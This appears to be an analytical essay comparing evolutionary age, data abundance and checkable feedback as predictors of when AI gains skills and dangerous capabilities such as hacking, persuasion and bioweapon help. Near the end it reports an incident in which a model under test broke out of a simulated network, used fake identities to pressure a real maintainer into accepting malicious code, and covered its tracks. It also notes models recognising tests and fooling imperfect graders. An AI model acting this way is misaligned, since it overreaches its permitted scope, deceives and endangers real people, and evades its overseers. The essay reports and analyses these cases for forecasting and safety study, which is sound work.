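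Speech recognition is harder to classify by evolutionary age because language is recent but hearing is ancient, so a defender of either account could choose the date that suits their case. Recordings with transcripts were plentiful. Brooks argues that speech programs also borrowed human knowledge, since telephone engineers had already worked out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and the programs start from a signal processed in much the same way.

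Evolutionary age predicts machines' progress in research mathematics better than data does. The skill is among the youngest humans have, and published proofs are poor data for learning it because they leave out the months of wrong turns. Yet machines could do it before they could handle objects as well as a child. Research mathematics therefore counts against data as the sole predictor, while object recognition counts against age.

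### The robot data gap

Both accounts predict that dexterity will come late, but for different reasons. Roboticists have tried to measure the shortage of data directly. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the material used to train a large model of text and images. A robot instead needs video paired with the commands that moved its motors. Companies collect this data by having people repeatedly steer robots through the same task by remote control. The largest such collection Goldberg knew of held about one year of data.

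Goldberg calculates that, at that rate, a robot with as much data as ChatGPT is 100,000 years away. The figure is more useful as a measure of the data gap than as a forecast, because 10,000 robots working round the clock would close the gap in ten years. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, had already gathered 22 years of data in four years from parcel-sorting machines, though only on that narrow task. He recommends putting robots to work on such tasks first and widening their range as the data accumulates.

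The gap also supports Erdil's point about learning methods. A ten-year-old can fold a towel after less than ten years of handling things. If robots need 100,000 years of data for the same job, the brain has a very large advantage in how it learns, and evolution is the obvious source. But nobody knows whether robots need that much data.

YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking, folding and stacking. Goldberg doubts that it can fill the gap, because programs can't yet recover the exact three-dimensional movement of fingers from a flat picture. *Vision-Language Models for Egocentric Video* (2026) says that even a perfectly understood demonstration wouldn't transfer directly to a robot, since a gripper has a different shape from a hand and touches things differently. According to *Data Standards for Humanoid Robotics* (2026), a useful record has to keep a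 particular body, scene, task, set of movements and outcome together. A film of someone folding a shirt doesn't include most of this information.

Brooks thinks the missing ingredient is touch. People had long built technology to record speech, images and writing for other people, and learning programs used those records. Nobody has built anything comparable for touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a Swedish experiment, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

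The experiment shows how much people use touch, but a machine might manage some other way. A reader of Brooks's essay mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks replied that she moves very differently from other people and could not do many factory tasks, such as finding an object by feel in a bag. Language is a more awkward precedent for his argument. As Brooks acknowledges, nearly everyone expected a program to need experience of the world to use words well, and text turned out to be enough. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids.

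Robots have improved since Brooks wrote in September 2025. Kardoudi (2026), in *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery*, reports that a hand made by the Chinese company Agilink learned to split silk strands, thread a needle and stitch under the guidance of a master embroiderer. This takes far finer control than folding towels, but it does not address Brooks's complaint that earlier hands learned one task and could not generalise. Fox (2026), in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots*, reports progress on generalisation too. The latest system from Figure, a Californian company, lets humanoid robots apply learned skills to unfamiliar homes and objects.

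Brooks had criticised Figure for relying on video. If Figure's robots can do jobs that people do by feel, without any touch sensing, he was wrong that dexterity requires it. Having the robots move objects that a camera can see clearly would not test his claim.

Researchers are also starting to collect the kind of data he asked for. Le Fil Robotique's *Evo-DexBench* (2026) describes a test of whether robot hands can transfer what they learn between related tasks after very few demonstrations. The test includes 30 tasks and 1,248 demonstrations recorded with simulated hands that carry 123 touch sensors. A human hand has more than a hundred times as many receptors, and Goldberg says simulations get contact forces wrong.

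### Why a cheap test of success matters

Walking is a problem for both the evolutionary-age account and the data account. Animals with backbones have walked for more than 350 million years and have had grasping, primate-like hands for a much shorter time, so by evolutionary age, walking should be harder for a machine than handling objects. Recorded motor commands are scarce for both skills. Yet Goldberg reports that training in simulation works well for robots that walk or even do backflips, and badly for robots that handle objects.

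A simulator can detect fairly accurately, and with little computation, whether a robot has fallen over, so the robot can practise millions of times. When a robot carries a glass of water, an error of less than a millimetre can make it drop the glass. Simulators can't model friction that finely, so the feedback the robot learns from is often wrong. Brooks would add that robots have solved a narrower problem than human walking. People store energy in their tendons at each step, whereas a full-sized humanoid uses powerful motors to stay upright and is dangerous when it falls, so he advises keeping three metres away.

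Frey and Osborne came close to this idea in 2013, when they expected computers to do well at tasks where success is quantifiable and easy to evaluate. Their reason was that a programmer could then write down the rules. Erdil points out another reason clear criteria now matter, which is that a program can use them to learn by trial and error.

Mathematics has an unusually good criterion. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a computer checks every step. Suppose that a model's attempts at a theorem succeed once in a thousand tries, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

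1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ,

which is over 99 percent for 5,000 attempts. Lean can pick out the successes, about five on average, and developers can train the model to make attempts like those more probable. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which contributed to a silver-medal score on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, learned from Lean's verdicts in this way.

If we replaced Lean with a judge who accepts every correct proof but also 5 percent of the wrong ones, the judge would accept about 5 correct proofs and about 250 wrong ones from the 5,000 attempts. Only about 2 percent of the accepted proofs would be correct, so training on them would mostly teach the model to fool the judge. Human ratings of legal arguments or letters of condolence are probably less reliable than this judge.

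The 2026 results came from mathematics, where such checking is possible. Late in the year an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a famous claim about the shapes four-dimensional spheres can take. GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that the main result has a proof in Lean. Nobody had written a proof for the model to copy. Anthropic's agents, by contrast, had a human proof to follow when they produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took them 11 days according to *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

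Checkable feedback therefore explains how a model gets beyond the examples people have left, which the data-abundance hypothesis cannot. It isn't the only possible explanation for these models' skill at mathematics, because they had also read an enormous amount of published mathematics and the skill is evolutionarily recent. Walking is better evidence against the evolutionary-age hypothesis, because it is ancient and machines still learned it by practice.

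Models also don't need an automatic check on every answer. Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song credited an AI model with the main ideas for a fast solution to a long-open problem about connecting networks, and that they checked the solution themselves. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. Either skills learned with automatic checking carry over to other work, or automatic checking matters less than the results in mathematics suggest.

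A checker also rewards only what it can check. Lean checks whether a proof is valid, not whether the theorem was worth proving. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists argued that solving famous problems is only a proxy for the real aim, understanding. The quality of the test also varies outside mathematics. A hacking program can quickly check whether it has broken in, while a biologist may wait weeks for an experiment.

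### An illustrative ranking

A small ranking shows how much depends on how one classifies the skills. The dates below are the rough years when machines first matched ordinary adults on standard tests, or matched experts in the case of chess, coding and mathematics.

| Skill | Rough date | Age | Data | Cheap automatic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | Recent | Much | Yes |
| Recognising objects in photographs | 2015 | Old | Much | No |
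| Transcribing speech | 2017 | Recent | Much | No |
| Social reading in text | 2024 | Disputed | Much | No |
| Coding | 2025 | Recent | Much | Yes |
| Research mathematics | 2026 | Recent | Little | Yes |
| Social reading in live scenes | Not yet | Disputed | Little | No |
| Dexterous manipulation | Not yet | Old | Little | No |

A predictor's score is the share of skill pairs for which it correctly predicts which skill AI acquired first, leaving out ties. For example, the evolutionary-age argument correctly predicts that AI acquired coding, a recent human skill, before dexterity, an old one. Guessing would get about half the pairs right.

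| Predictor | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|
| Age, with social reading recent in text and ancient in live scenes | 11 of 15 (73%) |
| Age, with both kinds of social reading ancient | 11 of 16 (69%) |
| Age, with both kinds recent | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Data, counting only usable records of human performance | 15 of 15 (100%) |
| Data, counting ordinary video as well | 5 of 7 (71%) |
| Checkable feedback | 9 of 15 (60%) |

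The evolutionary-age argument does best if its defenders split social reading into two skills, as they can now do with hindsight. Moravec treated social reading as a single ancient skill, which gives a score of 69 percent. If it is treated as a single recent skill, the argument does barely better than guessing, because it then gives no reason to expect live scenes to come so much later than text.

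Under the strict definition of data, the data hypothesis easily beats the others with a perfect score. That score overstates how well it predicts, because anyone who fills in such a table already knows the dates. The table also counts chess as a success for the hypothesis, but the computer that won in 1997 relied mostly on fast search and rules written by its programmers, so the supply of recorded games doesn't explain its success. If YouTube counts as data, dexterity and live scenes move into the data-rich group, and the hypothesis wrongly predicts that both would come before research mathematics.

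Checkable feedback is a poor predictor of when machines catch up with people, partly because programs learned to label photographs and transcribe speech by imitating people, without needing trial and error. It may better predict how far machines surpass people, because a program that learns from a reliable test can keep improving, whereas one that imitates people is unlikely to surpass them. Persuasion may be an exception, but the AI's advantage there came largely from writing more and writing faster.

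### Keeping the word "data" from stretching

The data-abundance hypothesis has the same weakness as Erdil's two conditions, because a defender can change what counts as abundant data after seeing the result. A defender can usually find some large collection to explain a success, and can explain a failure by saying the collection was the wrong kind, as with the million hours of video that taught V-JEPA 2 little about social scenes. In 2017, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without any human games, by playing against itself. If its games against itself count as data, every skill with a good simulator is rich in data, and the hypothesis can hardly fail. It is clearer to count only human performance as data and to treat what a program generates and tests for itself as checkable feedback.

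Luo and colleagues attribute many failures of language models to missing core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, space, number and other people that children show very early. They propose to supply it through large numbers of synthetic training examples. If this worked, supporters of either evolutionary age or data as a predictor could cite the result, because the missing abilities are evolutionarily old and training data would have supplied them.

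A fair test would start from a list of tasks that nobody drew up with AI in mind. The US Department of Labor's list of work tasks, which Schaal used, would be a reasonable source, though researchers would need to add ancient skills that few people are paid for, such as noticing that a friend is upset. They would draw tasks at random, so tasks that are easy or hard for everybody would stay in. Biologists who didn't know how machines had performed would date each skill. Other raters would estimate how many hours of usable human performance exist and how much work it takes to check one attempt. They would have to finish before anyone compared machines with people, and every comparison would need the same human standard, perhaps the median adult after equal practice.

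The researchers would also have to record how much effort developers had put into each task, because models can acquire a skill early if companies spend heavily on it, as they have on coding. A laboratory could avoid this problem by training copies of one model on the same task, with and without human examples and with and without an automatic test, and comparing how much each copy learned. It could then repeat the experiment for several old skills and several recent ones. The evolutionary-age argument predicts that the old skills would need more examples and more practice than the recent ones, even if both were equally available for every skill.

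## The order in which dangerous capabilities have arrived

No laboratory has run that experiment, but the record of the past few years is a rough substitute. Governments and AI companies worry especially about five dangerous capabilities: manipulating and deceiving people, hacking, helping someone make a biological weapon, automating AI research, and acting in the physical world through robots. Each of the three predictors implies an order in which AI systems should acquire these capabilities, and the orders differ most in where they place manipulation.

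### Three predicted orders

Hacking, AI research and modern biology are all recent human skills, so by the evolutionary-age argument, AI should acquire them first. Moravec expected manipulating people to come after nearly everything else. Handling objects is an even older skill, so by the same argument it should come later still.

The data-abundance hypothesis predicts that manipulation arrives early, because people have written so much that persuades, flatters or deceives. Programmers have also published a great deal of code and many accounts of its flaws, and biologists have published a vast literature. AI researchers publish papers, but they rarely record failed experiments and companies keep their best methods secret, so less data is available for AI research, and robotics has the least.

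Hacking is well suited to learning from feedback because it is immediately clear whether a break-in worked. AI researchers can often measure whether a change improved a model, though a large training run takes weeks. Feedback is slower or less reliable for the other three capabilities.

| Capability | Evolutionary age | Data | Checkable feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and deception | 4th | Joint 1st | Joint 3rd |
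| Hacking | Joint 1st | Joint 1st | 1st |
| Help with biological weapons | Joint 1st | Joint 1st | Joint 3rd |
| AI research | Joint 1st | 4th | 2nd |
| Physical action by robots | 5th | 5th | Joint 3rd |

Biology is the hardest capability to place in this order. Most of what biologists know is in print, but laboratory work also takes manual skill, which is old in evolutionary terms and poorly recorded in text.

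### What counts as arriving

A capability can arrive in at least four senses:

- **Laboratory demonstration:** a system does the dangerous thing at least once in a test.
- **Human parity:** it does the thing about as well as skilled people.
- **Safety threshold:** its developer announces that it has reached, or may have reached, a level that calls for extra precautions.
- **Real harm:** somebody outside the laboratory suffers from it.

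Laboratory demonstrations are too easy to find to be a good test of when a capability arrived. In 2016 a program called Mayhem won a contest held by DARPA, the American military research agency, by finding and exploiting software flaws without human help. It then came last against human teams at a hacking competition. If Mayhem counts as a demonstration, automated hacking arrived before the first modern language models.

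Dating capabilities by the first real harm they caused has the opposite problem, because causing harm may require hardly any skill. In 1979 a robot arm at a Ford plant in Michigan struck and killed a worker, Robert Williams. By that standard robots arrived first of the five, although the arm was dangerous mainly because it was heavy and could not detect him.

### Persuasion joins the list and leaves it

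The first broad tests found social abilities ahead of technical ones. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, hacking, spreading copies of themselves, and reasoning about themselves. The researchers found no strong dangerous capabilities. The models solved only the easier hacking exercises, but many people who chatted with them found them likeable.

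OpenAI's ratings followed a similar order. Its safety framework of 2023 graded models as low, medium, high or critical on four risks, and the first medium ratings came within seven months of one another:

| Risk | First model rated medium | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | GPT-4o | August 2024 |
| Biological and other weapons of mass destruction | o1-preview | September 2024 |
| Autonomy, including AI research | o3-mini | January 2025 |
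| Hacking | Deep research | February 2025 |

The table is unusual because one developer rated all the risks on one scale, but risks with the same rating were not necessarily equivalent. A medium rating for persuasion required only that a model's writing be about as persuasive as ordinary human writing, such as a news article, and GPT-4o barely qualified.

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the categories of risk it tracks but kept biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. The new framework covers risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI also wanted each risk to be measurable and its harm to be sudden or irreversible. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

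Five months later, Google DeepMind did the reverse and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model would reach it if people could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and this would likely cause severe harm. That July, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI had listed harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, and both companies signed the code.

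The companies disagreed about how to treat the danger, but neither decision implied that models were poor at persuasion. Under OpenAI's old framework, a model received a high rating if it was as persuasive as a nationally influential source, such as a major politician's campaign advertising. A model that can out-argue elite debaters and raise more money than professional canvassers might well meet that standard. OpenAI no longer gives this rating, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence of how dangerously persuasive models have become.

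Deception with AI had already done harm by then. In early 2024, criminals used AI-generated video of executives to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong into transferring about $25 million. People devised the fraud and used AI to supply the faces and voices. The case shows how useful a good imitation is to a fraudster, but it isn't evidence that an AI could have planned the deception.

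### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Hacking came later and advanced quickly. In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as high-risk for hacking, because the company could not rule out that the model had reached that level. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* also notes a marked jump that month with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On 7 April Anthropic announced an even stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and restricted it through Project Glasswing to selected organisations that would use it to secure their own software.

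Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months later. It distinguished finding a software flaw from writing an exploit, code that takes advantage of one. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

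The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing provided up to $100 million of credit for using the model, so the organisations may have found more simply because they searched more. When the maintainers of curl used Mythos Preview on its code, which was heavily audited and had already been checked by other AI tools, they got one minor flaw and four false alarms.

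Software can easily check whether an exploit works. In the ExploitGym test, for example, a model has to make a program reveal a secret string, which software can verify immediately. Suspected flaws are harder to check because somebody has to investigate whether they are harmless. Models still became good at finding flaws before they became good at exploiting them, which is the opposite of the order that checkable feedback would predict. Such feedback seems to explain the speed of the later jump in exploit writing better than it explains which skill came first. The two skills also help each other, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

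The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, called Mythos Preview a step up in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But Quinn, reporting on the same tests for the news site Digit, noted that AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Real attacks began before a model of this quality existed. An attacker who can choose among thousands of targets needs only enough skill to break into the weakest. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them, and that Claude had done most of the work. According to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the International AI Safety Report treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical in 2025 and described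 real incidents in 2026.

### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

Models reached expert level in written biology before they reached it in hacking. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent in 2025. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to suit their specialities.

A controlled trial found that models can pass much of this knowledge on to beginners. Zhang and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave computer-based biology problems to people without expertise. Those with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The assisted beginners also did better than experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. The models often did better still on their own, so the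 beginners were not making full use of them.

Laboratory work produced a very different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to do laboratory tasks with or without language models. Only 5.2 percent of those with models completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with the internet alone. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically reliable. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement, with a range from a modest disadvantage to a 2.6-fold benefit.

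The two trials used different people and different tasks, so we can't simply subtract one result from the other. Still, we would expect this contrast from both evolutionary age and training data. Text explains what to do much better than it conveys the manual skill to do it. Both trials tested 2025 models, and later models may give better help with lab work.

Companies adopted safeguards before they had evidence of laboratory success. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. In Anthropic's trial, people with the model had scored about 2.5 times as high on written plans as people without it. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later. Biology was thus the first of the five capabilities for which a major company activated its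 severe-risk safeguards, probably in part because a biological weapon could kill so many people that even a small chance of helping someone make one seemed too great.

### AI research with and without an automatic score

The evidence on automated AI research is newer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. A smaller pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), shows how fast the help is improving. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, a task that can be scored by timing the program. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight,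 a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared one model with another, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with working alone.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well it supports these figures.

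The acceleration surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI accelerating AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much, and AI's own work is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thought the company had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk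 but had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress.

Models remain weaker at tasks that nobody can score automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But they are improving even at these tasks. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

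Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a related objection using figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He compares estimates of how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with an 80 percent success rate. Extrapolations from METR's tests give lengths 33 times what OpenAI found on its own internal work and 41 times what Google found. Real research is messier than a test, and people often disagree about whether a result is good. But a model that handles only the well-defined parts can still speed up a laboratory by letting researchers spend more time on the rest.

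### Robots that fly and robots that grip

Physical action also covers very different skills. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues reported that an autonomous drone called Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It had practised mostly in simulation, where software could immediately detect whether it had passed through a gate or crashed. A racing drone touches nothing, so its training avoids the errors in simulated contact that hold back robot hands.

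Weapons can also be dangerous without dexterity. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones that could attack without a link to an operator, though it did not establish that such a drone had killed anyone without human control. No robot yet matches people at handling unfamiliar objects. The 2025 safety frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind set no threshold for robots.

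### Fake colleagues and malicious code

In July 2026 an AI system combined two of the five capabilities, although the categories suggest that each arrives separately. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated computer networks. AISI had deliberately given the models access to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In ten of the runs, models went beyond the simulation and took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, mostly in one sustained effort.

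In the most serious case, the model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project:

1. It researched the people who maintained the project.
2. It proposed a change to the software that contained the malicious code.
3. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change.
4. When somebody challenged the change in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

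The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm.

Neither the hacking nor the manipulation was good enough to succeed, but one can make up for weakness in the other. Suppose a careful maintainer approves malicious code 1 percent of the time, and pressure from apparent colleagues raises this to 5 percent. Over 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

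1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent without the pressure, and

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent with it.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a separate threshold for each capability can miss a risk. A model could remain below the thresholds for both hacking and manipulation even though the combination of the two was dangerous.

The attack required some planning theory of mind, since the model acted to change what a particular person believed, but it didn't have to read him well. Mythos 5 may have learned the plan from text about an earlier attack on a widely used program called XZ Utils, which became public in 2024. Someone had spent years gaining control of the program, helped by probably fake accounts that pressed its overworked maintainer to accept a new partner, and security researchers wrote about the scheme at length online. If Mythos 5 did learn the plan this way, the incident is partly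 a success for the data-abundance hypothesis.

How much the model understood is uncertain. In some runs, a faulty prompt led it to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding the permitted scope, but it behaved the same way in runs with correct instructions. AISI could not establish when the model knew it was dealing with the real world. When AISI later replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make an attack less likely. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

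The incident does not fit neatly under any of the four definitions. It began as a laboratory test, but the maintainer was real, and only his judgement prevented harm. Models had also got out of simulations before. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a mistake in an outside tester's setup let them reach the internet.

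### Hits and misses

The dates below come from the evidence above and from the persuasion experiments. Some are debatable by a year or so.

| Capability | Matched skilled people | Severe-risk threshold | First real harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation and deception | 2025, in short text conversations | None announced | 2024 or earlier |
| Help with biological weapons | 2025, in written work only | May 2025 | None known |
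| Hacking | 2026 | February 2026 | 2025 |
| AI research | 2026, where work has an automatic score | November 2026 | None known |
| Physical action by robots | Not yet for handling objects | No category | 1979 |

One can score the predictors on pairs of capabilities as on pairs of skills, again leaving out ties. Two capabilities tie if the predictor ranks them equally, if neither has arrived, or if the evidence places both in the same year without giving the months. For the severe-risk threshold, manipulation counts as not having arrived. The two rows based on developers' ratings exclude robots.

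| Meaning of "arrived" | Evolutionary age | Data | Checkable feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched skilled people | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| OpenAI's first medium ratings | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Severe-risk threshold | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Real harm | 0 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Data is the best predictor overall. It is right about manipulation and robots when the standard is human skill, and another predictor beats it only on severe-risk thresholds. Its perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because four of the six pairs only require robots to come last, which evolutionary age also predicts.

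Evolutionary age gets its own perfect score because there was no announcement about manipulation. If OpenAI had kept its persuasion category and rated a model high in 2025, the score could have fallen to zero. The score therefore depends heavily on one company's decision about which risks to track.

Checkable feedback is a poor guide to which category of dangerous capability comes first, mainly because models became good at persuasion and written biology without it. It is a better guide to progress within a category. Models are stronger at research tasks with an automatic score than at judging what is worth doing, and robots learned to race drones before they could handle objects reliably. Developers can probably use feedback to predict where a model will improve fastest.

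Five capabilities are too few to establish whether age or data is the right predictor. Two of the twelve scores in the table are perfect, but randomly shuffling the capabilities within each row, keeping the same pattern of dates and ties, would produce about 1.7 perfect scores on average. A supporter of either predictor could claim complete success by choosing the definition after seeing the dates, so the scores do show how fragile such claims are.

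Money and tools also affect the order. Companies spend heavily on training models to code because customers pay for it, and a model that writes and repairs software well has learned much of what a hacker needs. Nobody has a comparable commercial reason to train models to help with biological weapons, and companies try to prevent such help. A model with a terminal can also run an exploit itself, while one that gives biological advice depends on a person to carry it out. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 could contact a real maintainer only because it had an internet connection.

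Supporters of the data-abundance hypothesis can reply that spending often helps by buying data, and supporters of checkable feedback can say that a terminal helps by providing feedback. Both replies are fair, but they make both predictors harder to disprove. Someone forecasting the next dangerous capability should therefore record the expected spending and the model's tools as well as its data and feedback, and decide in advance which kind of arrival to count.

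Comparisons within one category would be more informative, because spending and tools differ less there. Researchers could divide hacking into finding flaws, writing exploits, moving through a defended network and deceiving the staff, and divide the other categories similarly. Testing twenty or thirty narrower skills would give researchers many more chances to prove the predictors wrong. It would also show which skills a model can already combine, something the maintainer in July had to discover for himself.
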